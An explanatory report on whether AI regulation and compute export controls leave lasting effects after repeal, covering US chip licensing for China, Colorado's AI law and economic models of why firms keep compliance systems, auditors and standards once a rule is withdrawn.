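# Does AI governance infrastructure survive repeal, and can compute controls be undone?

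## What a repeal removes and what it can leave behind

AI governance is the collection of laws, orders, licences and agencies through which governments try to steer how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is only a few years old, and since January 2025 governments have revoked, rewritten, delayed or stopped enforcing several of its best-known parts. Withdrawing a rule ends a legal duty, but the people companies hired to meet that duty don't immediately lose their jobs, the auditors still have their methods, and a foreign rival that built a factory because the rule cut off its imports still has the factory. How much of this lasts depends on what it costs to keep and who still wants it.

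The trade in AI chips between the United States and China, for example, did not return to its old state when Washington loosened its export controls. The United States began to restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the American chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, and within six weeks the Commerce Department had changed its licensing policy to match. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some sales followed, but Beijing, which wants its technology companies to use Chinese processors, held back permission for large imports. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting to enter the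 mainland, as Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and in November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping.

### How governments withdraw a rule

Withdrawal means any act that ends or suspends a legal duty, and these acts differ mainly in who has to perform them. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, a written instruction to the federal government, by signing another one. Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI this way on his first day back in office. But the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that it was still unclear what would happen to the guidance the White House budget office had written under that order.

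Licensing policy can change almost as fast. The Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling another chip, the H20, to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. US agencies must normally publish a draft and invite objections before they write or cancel a regulation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from this procedure, called notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for the H200, therefore took effect the day it was published.

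An agency can also leave a rule on the books and stop enforcing it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced AI models. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that its officers would not enforce the rule, which remained legally in effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO disagreed, finding that the instruction to staff was final, covered everyone subject to the rule, and was itself a rule that the department had to submit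 to Congress.

Exporters therefore had to decide whether to follow the regulation or the press release. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise complying with the rules as published. The department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, eighteen months after the press release, in a regulation described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Procedure alone cannot explain the delay, because the rescinding regulation was due to take effect on publication, with public comments accepted afterward.

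Statutes are slower to undo because a legislature has to act. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024 that was due to start in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a law effective from January 2027, which the governor signed on 14 May (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but kept duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

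A suspended rule may have a set date for its return. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the Commerce Department, extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies own by half or more. In November it suspended the extension for a year and specified in the regulation that it would return on 10 November 2026, as explained in Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). Officials who want to keep the rule from returning must act again before that date, whereas usually officials must act to bring a rule back.

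Finally, a higher law can override a lower one, which American lawyers call preemption. Trump's order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement with a similar aim in July 2026. Neither is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law alone (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Only Congress could settle the matter with an override, and the Senate earlier voted down a broad version by 99 to 1.

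Legal reversibility concerns whether, how quickly and by whom a rule's text can be returned to what it was. Practical reversibility concerns whether conduct, markets and institutions go back too. Either can change without the other. With the H200, the text changed but trade largely did not follow. With the Diffusion Rule, GAO found that the rights and obligations no longer functioned in practice, although the text had not changed. Molk (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, objects to the common picture of regulation as an on-off switch and argues that regulators face different problems at each stage of an industry's regulatory history. An industry that was once under a rule is in a different condition from one that never was, even when the same law now applies to both.

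### What people build to meet a rule

Compliance infrastructure is the staff, documents, software, auditors, standards, reporting channels and agencies that people build to meet or enforce a rule. A draft bill that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026 contains most of these parts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model. It would also legally protect employees who report wrongdoing, and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, $300 million over three years to oversee these measures.

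Each part costs money to build and to run. Stopping it saves the running cost but does not recover the money already spent on building it.

| Part | Cost of building it | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Recruitment and training | Salaries, every year |
| Policies and technical documents | Writing the first version | Updates for new products and new rules |
| Software for logs, customer checks and reports | Purchase or development, and fitting it to existing systems | Maintenance and subscriptions |
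| Outside auditors and test laboratories | Methods, equipment, accreditation | A fee for each audit or test |
| Technical standards | Long committee work by experts | Occasional revision |
| Reporting channels | Forms, legal protections, secure systems | People who read the reports and act on them |
| Agencies | A founding law or order, recruitment | An annual budget |

The split between upfront and recurring costs varies a lot. A standard is expensive to write but cheap to leave in force, whereas the tenth six-monthly audit costs roughly as much as the first. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measure firms' compliance spending by the labour they devote to it, a suitable measure because staff are often the largest recurring expense. The essay *In-House Regulators* argues that regulatory staff inside companies are "sticky" because the investments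 firms make around them protect them from immediate dismissal when the government deregulates.

Loosening a rule can also create infrastructure. An exporter who wants an H200 application considered under the new policy needs an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that submitting a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and expected about 100 more applications a year. The time estimate doesn't include the laboratory's work or the buyer's screening.

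### Compute, AI chips and export licences

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which data centres link together by the thousand. The amount used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in the thirteen years before Heim, Anderljung and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They explain why governments find chips convenient to regulate. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike ideas, and officials can count them and measure their performance. Very few companies can design or manufacture advanced chips, or make the machines that produce them. Heim and colleagues also explain that such controls may weaken without any repeal, because better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

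An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of controlled items and decides on applications. The licence requirement can also apply after a chip's first sale, when the buyer ships it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. How strict the system is depends on whether a shipment needs a licence and how officials review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials expect to refuse an application unless there is reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts. The January 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for China but moved chips below two technical ceilings from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

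One ceiling for case-by-case review is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 per chip. The regulations calculate TPP from the number of operations a chip performs each second and the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, based on the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 12 million TPP is about 750 H200s.

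An export licence does not oblige anyone to buy chips, and it does not bind the importing country's government. A company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in a third country's data centre. The November 2026 regulation that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also requires a licence for such rentals once a data centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP.

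### Hysteresis and its neighbours

Regulatory hysteresis is a lasting effect of a rule after its withdrawal, so that returning to the old law does not bring back the old behaviour. James Alfred Ewing coined "hysteresis" in the nineteenth century, while studying iron in magnetic fields, to describe how the metal stays magnetised after the field is gone, as Isaac (1992) recounts in *Hysteresis*. Economists adopted the word for lasting effects of temporary events. For example, a temporary swing in the exchange rate may draw foreign firms into a market, and because they have already paid to enter, they stay when the rate swings back.

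Isaac cautions that the past can affect the present only through traces that exist now. Anyone who attributes today's conduct to a repealed rule should therefore be able to name the trace, such as a trained auditor, a signed contract or a working production line. Investigators often cannot observe the trace directly, so they use the rule's history as a proxy.

Path dependence is related to hysteresis, and some economists use the terms interchangeably. It is most useful as a name for the process by which earlier steps make some later choices easier and others harder, which can happen without a repeal. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, described this process when he said of federal override that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Each new state law adds to what Congress would have to displace. Hysteresis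 is a possible result of such a process, observed after the government has withdrawn the rule.

Hysteresis requires only that restoring the earlier state is costly, whereas irreversibility means that nobody can restore it at any cost. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, shows why a small cost is enough. When the future is uncertain and a decision is costly to reverse, doing nothing is the best course under a range of conditions. Within that range, a company without a compliance system will not build one, while a company that differs only in already having one will not scrap it. Similarly, magnetised iron stays magnetised when the original field is removed, but loses its magnetism under heat or an opposing field. Undoing a rule's effects may also require measures to counteract them, beyond repealing the rule.

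Delay is easily mistaken for hysteresis. Old behaviour continues for a while after a repeal because contracts have not yet run out, budgets follow an annual cycle, and managers wait to see whether the repeal will hold. These effects are temporary, but a survey three months after a repeal can seldom distinguish them from hysteresis.

### The test: before, under and after

*Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies* (Costa and Gerard, 2021) offers a model for measuring whether a policy's effects persist after it ends. In 2001 the Brazilian government rationed household electricity in much of the country for nine months. Households that missed their targets faced fines and possible disconnection, and those that beat them earned bonuses. Supply and prices returned to normal in February 2002. Costa and Gerard estimate that the programme cut residential use by 23% and that half of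 the cut persisted for at least twelve years.

The estimate depends on how much electricity Brazilians would have used without rationing. According to an article on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the research compares monthly figures before, during and after the rationing with those of southern states where the government did not ration. The information campaign and the subsidies for efficient appliances covered the whole country, including the south, so the comparison isolates the added effect of rationing.

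The same reasoning works for any rule. Let U be behaviour under the rule and A behaviour after its withdrawal, and let U* and A* be the best estimates of what behaviour would have been at those two times had the rule never existed. The share of the effect that persists is then

(A − A*) / (U − U*)

In Brazil this value is about one half. Zero means the effect disappeared completely after repeal, and a value above one means it kept growing, as it might if a control spurred a rival industry. Data from before the rule show whether the comparison group was following the same trend.

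This method is harder to apply to AI rules for three reasons. A national chip control has no comparison group like southern Brazil, because every Chinese buyer came under it at once, so A* has to come from forecasts or from the record of similar industries. Companies also prepare for rules ahead of time, so a law like Colorado's first one may have changed conduct without ever taking effect. The "before" period therefore has to end when a rule becomes likely rather than when it takes effect. And where a replacement keeps some of the old duties, as Colorado's does, a company that still keeps records may be doing so to obey the new law.

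## Why a company keeps or scraps a compliance system after repeal

When a government withdraws a rule, each company that built a system to comply with it must decide whether to keep paying for that system. Economists worked out the logic of such decisions in the 1980s, while studying whether foreign firms that had entered the American market when the dollar was strong would leave once it fell.

### Entry and exit happen at different prices

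The dollar rose steeply between 1980 and 1985, which made foreign goods cheap in the United States. Many business people doubted the conventional forecast that trade would return to its old pattern, after some lag, when the dollar came down. Foreign companies had by then paid for marketing, distribution and a reputation, and American companies had abandoned markets that would be expensive to win back.

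Baldwin and Krugman turned these doubts into a model in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (1986). A foreign firm pays a large cost to enter a market and a smaller one in each later period to stay. Because staying is cheaper than entering, the firm enters only when the dollar rises above one exchange rate and leaves only when it falls below a second, lower one. Between the two rates, import volume depends on whether the firm is already in the market, and therefore on past exchange rates.

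Small currency swings stay inside this range and have no lasting effect. A large one brings the firm into the market, and the firm stays when the dollar returns to its old level. The subtitle of *Hysteresis In Import Prices* calls this kind of position a *beachhead*. Baldwin and Krugman distinguish the effect from a lag by imagining that the dollar rises sharply, falls back and then never moves again. A lagged response would eventually fade to nothing, but in their model imports stay higher for good. They also found that the effect persists across many industries when those industries differ mainly in how competitive the foreign firms are. Some firm might be expected always to be about to enter or leave, but there was still a range of exchange rates within which none did. Evidence from real trade is thinner than the theory, and Campbell (2020) remarks on how few recent empirical studies exist.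 Campbell compared American manufacturing sectors that were more and less exposed to trade, and found that temporary exchange-rate swings had a surprisingly persistent impact.

Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. If the firm expected the price to stay where it was, it would enter once the price covered its running cost plus the interest on its entry cost, and leave once the price fell below its running cost by more than the interest on any exit cost. Under uncertainty, the firm waits longer in both directions. An idle firm holds out for a higher price because the current one may not last, and an active firm tolerates a lower price because it may recover. Dixit found a significant gap between the entry and exit prices even when sunk costs were small. This would explain why firms often absorb operating losses for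 long periods before they close, a pattern he described in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992).

### A model of the decision

The same reasoning applies to a compliance system, with the rule in the place of the strong dollar. The decision depends on five quantities:

- K, the cost of building the system
- m, the cost of running it each year
- b, the yearly benefit that survives repeal, because customers, insurers, courts or other jurisdictions still reward the company for having the system
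- r, the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the company could earn on its money elsewhere
- L, the chance each year that the rule returns

Take a company that already has the system. Keeping it for another year costs m − b more than scrapping it. But if the company scraps the system and the rule returns, it must pay K again, and the chance of that in any year is L. The company should therefore keep the system if m − b is less than LK, which is the same as

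b > m − LK

Now take a company in the same position without a system. If it builds this year rather than next, it pays a year's running costs, gives up a year's return on K, and gains b. It builds unprompted only if

b > m + rK

The chance that the rule comes back does not affect this second condition. A company that builds now pays K either way, and a company that waits pays K if the rule comes back, so waiting saves only the return on that money and the net running cost in the meantime.

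Between the two thresholds lies a band of width (r + L)K. A company whose b falls inside it keeps a system it has but does not build one it lacks, so history decides. Both conditions follow from one expression for what it is worth to have the system rather than not:

V = (b − m + LK) / (r + L)

The top line is the system's net yearly benefit, including the expected saving from not having to rebuild it later. A company without a system builds one if V is greater than K, and a company with a system keeps it if V is greater than zero.

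Suppose that K is $2 million, m is $0.6 million, b is $0.3 million and r is 8%. After repeal, the company loses $0.3 million a year on the system. Without the rule, it would not have built the system, because that would take a benefit above $0.76 million a year. If the rule has a 20% chance of returning each year, the benefit needed to justify keeping the system is $0.2 million a year, so the company keeps it. If the chance is 10%, the benefit needed is $0.4 million, so the company scraps it. The decision changes at 15%. The average waiting time gives a rough check. At 20%, the rule returns after five years on average, and keeping the system that long loses $1.5 million but avoids spending $2 million. At 10%, it returns after ten years on average, and the loss is $3 million.

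Companies in an industry differ in how much benefit survives repeal. Suppose, for illustration, that b is spread evenly across companies from zero to $1 million and the other figures stay the same. Then 24% of companies would have a system if the rule had never existed, and all companies have one while it is in force. The last column below shows the share of the rule's effect that remains after repeal, the measure used for the Brazilian electricity programme.

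| Yearly chance that the rule returns | Company keeps its system if b exceeds | Companies with a system after repeal | Share of the rule's effect that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.6m | 40% | 21% |
| 10% | $0.4m | 60% | 47% |
| 20% | $0.2m | 80% | 74% |

The industry responds gradually, even though each company either keeps its system or scraps it. Some of the effect persists even in the first row, where everyone is certain that the rule has gone for good, because for some companies b covers the cost of running the system but would not have repaid the cost of building it.

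The table also implies that how officials withdraw a rule matters. If they suspend it until a fixed date, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with its restrictions on firms owned by blacklisted companies, L is close to one unless companies expect another extension. With these figures, a company would then keep its system through a one-year suspension even if nobody else rewarded it for doing so, because running the system would cost $0.6 million and starting again would cost $2 million.

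### Money already spent is no reason to continue

The $2 million in the condition for keeping is the cost of rebuilding the system. What the company originally spent doesn't affect the decision, because that money is gone whether it keeps the system or not. If it had spent $5 million on a system it could now replace for $2 million, it would make the same choice. If it had spent $2 million but better software had since cut the cost of rebuilding to $1 million, it would scrap the system even with a 20% chance of the rule's return, because a lower rebuilding cost raises the probability of return needed to justify keeping it. Anything that makes compliance cheaper to rebuild, including automation, therefore makes a company more likely to scrap its system.

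*Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) argues that it makes sense for a firm to bear some losses to stay in an industry if returning later would mean paying some or all of the entry cost again. If entry cost nothing, the firm could leave and come back when conditions improved. The paper therefore holds that business schools go too far in teaching students to ignore sunk costs. It tests the idea on a large sample of public corporations that could have closed business units. Uncertainty about an industry's future made firms less likely to leave it, but only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable.

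Sunk costs can't be observed directly, so O'Brien and Folta estimated them partly from how technology-intensive an industry was. They reasoned that the knowledge a firm gains from research is hard to sell and of little use elsewhere. Much of a compliance system is also hard to sell or reuse. For example, a risk register for one company's products is worth almost nothing to another company.

Their result does not rule out the sunk-cost fallacy, because a manager who cannot bear to waste past spending would also stay. O'Brien and Folta accept that the two explanations make fairly similar predictions. They prefer the rational one partly because researchers who tried to produce the fallacy in the laboratory found only a small and erratic effect. The predictions differ when rebuilding has become much cheaper than the original purchase. If a company then keeps running an expensive old system that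 brings little benefit, and the rule is unlikely to return, it is probably committing the fallacy.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The model assumes that the company recovers none of K if it scraps the system. If it could recover a sum S by selling or redeploying part of the system, the threshold for keeping it would rise by (r + L)S. With a 20% chance of the rule's return, a resale value of $0.5 million raises the threshold from $0.2 million to $0.34 million, so the company in the example scraps a system it would otherwise have kept. If it could recover the full $2 million, the band would vanish and history would no longer affect the decision.

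The model also leaves out the cost of scrapping. In practice a company may have to pay severance or contract termination fees, and a scrapping cost of X lowers the threshold for keeping by (r + L)X. At a 10% chance of return, where the company in the example would scrap its system, a scrapping cost of $0.6 million is just enough to make it keep the system.

Treating L as constant is the least realistic assumption. After an election, a court ruling or a new bill, companies revise their estimate of the chance that the law will return. If that estimate starts at 20% and falls as the repeal comes to look permanent, the company keeps its system at first and scraps it once the estimate drops below 15%.

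A repealed rule seldom comes back in the same form. If there is a 20% chance of a new rule but the old system would cover only half the cost of meeting it, the expected saving on rebuilding falls by half, and the company should act as though the chance were 10%. But in the model, a company can also rebuild instantly. If rebuilding took months and the company lost $1.5 million in profit while it waited for approval to sell, a company that had scrapped its system would lose $3.5 million under a new rule instead of $2 million. It would then be better to keep the system even if the chance of a new rule were only 10%.

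Finally, the model treats b as known and fixed, but uncertainty about b widens the band, as it does in Dixit's analysis. With b fixed, the company that faces a 10% chance of the rule's return should scrap its system. Suppose instead that b is $0.3 million this year, and that within a year the company will learn whether its customers and insurers still care about the system. If they do, b will be $0.6 million from then on, and if they do not, zero. The odds are even, so the average is still $0.3 million. In the good case the system will be worth $1.11 million by the formula for V, and in the bad case the company can scrap it. Allowing for the chance that the rule returns first, this prospect is worth about $0.5 million. Waiting for the news costs only $0.1 million, the year's loss of $0.3 million less the $0.2 million expected saving on rebuilding. The company should therefore keep the system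 for the year, although the average benefit has not changed.

Uncertainty discourages a company without a system from building one in the same way. If b is $0.8 million, slightly above the threshold for building, but is equally likely to move to $1.1 million or $0.5 million next year, the company loses only $0.04 million by waiting. It also avoids a 50% chance of having spent $2 million on a system worth $0.56 million.

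The more confused the aftermath of a repeal, then, the more companies will keep what they have until the confusion clears.

### Mothballing and keeping only part

Companies have options between running a compliance system and scrapping it. For example, they can mothball it, which means stopping the work but keeping enough of the system to restart it for less than the cost of building a new one.

Owners of offshore drilling ships routinely keep idle ships instead of scrapping them, because reactivating one costs much less than buying a new one. In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão examined the market after the 2014 oil price crash. They put the cost of operating a drillship at about $45.6 million a year, slightly more than it could then earn. An idle ship cost about $5.5 million a year to maintain and $60 million to reactivate, while a new one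 cost $346.5 million. Some owners kept part of the crew (warm stacking), and others dismissed everyone (cold stacking). In December 2018, 52 of the world's 109 drillships were idle. Martin and Brandão concluded that rates were too low to justify buying a new ship or reactivating an idle one, but that owners were right not to scrap idle ships, even though each would have brought in about $30 million as steel.

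A company that mothballs its compliance system might archive the documents and code and keep one employee who understands them. It would lose most of b, since customers who want evidence of testing will not accept two-year-old records. Suppose that b falls to zero, upkeep costs $0.05 million a year, and restarting costs $1 million instead of $2 million. With the earlier figures, the company should scrap the system if the yearly chance of the rule's return is below 5%, mothball it between 5% and 25%, and keep it running above 25%. Mothballing is therefore now the best choice in both earlier examples, where the chance was 10% and 20%.

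Mothballing a compliance system is not always worthwhile. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, analysed a firm that can either mothball its operations or exit permanently. They found that mothballing is worthwhile only when prices are trending upward strongly enough and are uncertain enough. A mothballed compliance system also decays as staff forget how to run it and products change, so the cost of restarting it rises towards the cost of building a new one.

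Mothballing makes persistence harder to see. Someone who counts only working systems after a repeal would miss a company that could restore its mothballed system for half the original price. That company is much closer to returning to the earlier situation than one that deleted everything.

A company can also keep some parts of a system and drop others, because the parts differ in what they cost to build and run. The example system has two parts. Documents and software cost $1.6 million to build and $0.2 million a year to run, and bring in $0.1 million a year. Specialist staff and outside audits cost $0.4 million to set up and $0.4 million a year to run, and bring in $0.2 million a year. At a 10% chance that the rules return, the company would scrap the system if it had to keep or drop it whole. If it can decide on each part separately, it should keep the documents and software, because their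 yearly benefit is above their $0.04 million threshold, and drop the staff and audits, because theirs is below the $0.36 million threshold. It should drop the staff and audits at a 20% chance as well. The calculation assumes that the parts work separately, which is only partly true. Software can go on writing logs after the compliance team has left, but a log that nobody reads does little to make a product safer. The parts that survive repeal may therefore be those that were expensive to build and cheap to run, even if other parts did more good.

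### When companies follow one another

The analysis so far assumes that each company decides alone. But b may depend on what other companies do. For example, a customer who asks for a safety report because most suppliers publish one may stop asking when most suppliers stop. Enforcement can also depend on compliance. Two formal models published in late 2026 examine such feedback, but both concern the opposite kind of persistence, in which compliance collapses and returns slowly after the authorities restore the old conditions. Both are theoretical, and neither concerns AI companies.

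Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, take tax as their main case. Each person in their model either pays or evades, and people tend to copy those who are doing better. The tax authority's budget is a share of the taxes paid, so when more people evade, it has less money and catches fewer evaders. Evasion then becomes more profitable, and more people copy it. Within a certain range of budgets, the population can settle at either high compliance or widespread evasion, depending on where it started.

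Meacci and colleagues simulated a budget that slowly shrank and then slowly grew, with a fine equal to thirty years of tax. Compliance collapsed when the budget share fell to about 0.023 and returned only when it rose to about 0.042. Part of this gap arises because the population reacts slowly near each threshold. If officials hold the budget constant, compliance and collapse are both possible only in a narrower range, from 0.0274 to 0.0372. Even with a constant budget 50% above the level needed for recovery, evaders take 87 years to fall below 5% of the population in the model.

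The collapse occurs only if the enforcement budget rises and falls with compliance and pays for something that changes people's incentives, such as fines. If the budget is a fixed amount, the population has only one equilibrium and there is no hysteresis. An AI agency funded by fees from the companies it registers could therefore collapse in this way. An agency with a fixed sum, like the one the draft bill in Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would not, at least by this mechanism. Meacci and colleagues caution that the fixed-budget result holds for their simple population of payers and evaders and may fail in one with several social classes. They took their parameter values from an earlier theoretical model instead of estimating them from tax data, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the figures.

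*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models drug companies, their regulators and the public. Its central variable is friction, an index of approval delays, compliance costs and administrative burden. Higher friction makes complying more expensive, while subsidies, fines and public anger make it more worthwhile. In the model, compliance collapses once friction passes about 0.81, because even full inspection and full public attention can no longer make complying worthwhile for a company.

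In Polyak and Zdyrski's model, unlike the tax model, compliance collapses and recovers at the same threshold in the long run, and they state that it does not have two stable outcomes. But the subsidy needed to reach high compliance within a given time depends on how many companies comply at the start. They simulated 150 units of time, each roughly a year, with friction just below the collapse point. If 95% of companies complied at the start, a subsidy of 0.325 was enough to bring compliance above 90%, whereas if only 5% did, it took 0.35. Companies in the model copy successful rivals, and when almost nobody complies there are few compliant rivals to copy.

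A difference of 0.025 in the subsidy is small, and the data behind the model are weak. Polyak and Zdyrski fitted eight constants to eight observations, one every two years from 2010 to 2024. Four of the constants ended at limits set in advance. They suggest the same dynamic may apply to AI, where costly safety testing might lead companies to treat fines as an ordinary expense, but they offer no evidence from AI companies.

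## Whether auditors, standards, trained staff and agencies outlast the rule

A company that keeps its compliance system after a repeal still needs an auditor to check the system, a standard to check it against, trained people to hire when its own staff leave, and sometimes an agency that reads its reports. Companies share these, so whether they last depends partly on how many other companies keep using them.

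### Increasing returns

In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because continuing becomes more rewarding relative to the alternatives. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls settles at a level nobody can predict, and early draws affect that level far more than late ones.

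The four conditions that Pierson says produce increasing returns come from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. High set-up costs encourage people to stick with one option and spread the cost over more use. People get better at using a system with practice. Coordination makes a system more valuable to each user as others adopt it. People also tend to choose what they expect others to choose, which helps make the expectation come true. The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four conditions apply to institutions too. For the shared parts of compliance infrastructure, the set-up costs are the costs of building each part, and the other three conditions apply as follows.

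| | Auditors | Technical standards | Compliance staff | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Each audit makes the next one quicker | Users find ambiguities and committees fix them | Staff learn which products cause trouble | Inspectors learn where companies tend to fail |
| Coordination | Customers can compare companies that use similar audits | Contracts and software refer to one text | Staff can move between companies that work alike | Other regulators rely on its findings |
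| Expectations | Auditors train recruits if they expect clients | Companies adopt the standard they expect others to adopt | People enter a profession they expect to grow | Companies cooperate with an agency they expect to last |

After a repeal, the training and the test methods still exist, at least for a while. Coordination and expectations depend on what other people are doing now, so once companies start to leave, each departure gives the rest less reason to stay. A rule that lasted ten years should leave more behind than one that lasted a year, because more people had time to train, invest and adjust to each other.

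Economists have disputed how often increasing returns trap people in a bad arrangement. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this seldom happens in markets, because investors can profit by backing the better alternative. Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital to capture its long-term benefits. He also considers politics harder to reverse than markets, because politicians think short-term and political systems are designed to make change difficult. That difficulty protects a rule while it is in force, but once the government withdraws it, the rule's supporters face the same difficulty because they must assemble a majority to bring it back.

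### How an audit market unravels

Suppose an audit firm spends $3 million a year on specialists, equipment and accreditation, however many clients it has. Each client brings in $50,000 a year after the direct cost of its audit, so the firm needs 60 clients to break even. While the rule is in force, it has 100 clients and makes a profit of $2 million a year. After repeal, only 55 still want an audit, perhaps because their customers or insurers ask for one, and the firm loses $250,000 a year.

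The firm can raise its price. With 55 clients, it needs about $4,500 more from each to cover its fixed costs. If one client leaves for every $2,000 added to the price, the firm can still break even by charging $10,000 more, with 50 clients each bringing in $60,000.

If one client leaves for every $1,000 increase, no price will cover the firm's fixed costs. Adding $4,500 leaves about 50 clients, who would each have to pay $10,000 above the old price to cover those costs. That increase would leave 45, who would have to pay more again. The most the firm could collect at any price is about $2.76 million, which is less than its fixed costs. A modest difference in how clients react to the price therefore determines whether the firm ends up with half its old clients or none.

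When an audit firm closes, some of its clients give up on audits and others look for another auditor. If a rival has the same costs and is also down to 55 clients, it needs only five of the closed firm's clients to break even. The market would then probably continue with fewer auditors, unless the rival closes before those clients arrive. An auditor that also checks software for banks or hospitals is safer, since it can spread its fixed costs over work that the repeal does not affect.

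The firm could also cut its fixed costs to $2.75 million a year, which 55 clients would cover. But it might do so by dismissing the specialists who find the hardest problems, leaving audits that have the same name but find less.

An audit market is harder to rebuild than to keep open. A new audit firm would have to go from no clients to 60, and companies cannot buy audits until a firm offers them. A market that closed after a repeal might therefore stay closed even with enough demand to have kept it open. If the rule came back, demand would return on the day it took effect, but auditors would still need time to train and gain accreditation.

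### Standards last as documents

A published technical standard can survive a repeal with little or no revenue because keeping it available costs almost nothing. Contracts that refer to it remain valid, and engineers who learned its terms keep using them. If lawmakers later want a new rule, they can start from the existing standard.

Standards become less useful when nobody updates them. The experts who write them often do so on their employers' time, and employers that no longer have to comply have less reason to pay for that work. If a fifth of a standard's still-current provisions went out of date each year, about half would be current after three years. The rate depends on the subject. A standard for screw threads can go decades without revision, whereas a test designed for a chatbot that answers questions is a poor guide to an AI system that works unsupervised for a day. AI companies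 could also keep claiming to meet an obsolete standard, which would mislead customers who do not know it is out of date.

### Compliance staff as a constituency

Compliance staff have an interest in keeping their jobs and can argue for them. The essay *In-House Regulators* describes how they might do so, mainly with examples from banking after the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. JPMorgan Chase increased its control staff from 24,000 to 43,000 between 2011 and 2015, and its annual spending on controls from $6 billion to about $9 billion. At Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, the chief risk officer began reporting to the board of directors as well as to executives.

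When the government deregulates, senior managers have to ask compliance staff how much compliance work is still necessary. The staff know the rules better than their managers do, and can cite recent penalties as evidence that the risk remains. In February 2018, for example, under a president committed to deregulation, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its controls. Compliance staff may also have built data systems that only they understand. Banks gathered detailed risk data for the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, and the same data helps traders judge whether a deal is worthwhile. Stock analysts also ask for the figures and have criticised banks that do not provide them.

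Some compliance teams find a new purpose. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, required investment advisers to vote their clients' shares in the clients' interest. The asset manager State Street set up a team to decide its votes. The team's work later became part of the firm's marketing, most visibly when the firm placed *Fearless Girl*, a bronze statue, in front of the Wall Street bull to promote women on company boards. According to the essay, the team would probably survive the rule's repeal, but by then it may be serving sales as much as the rule's purpose.

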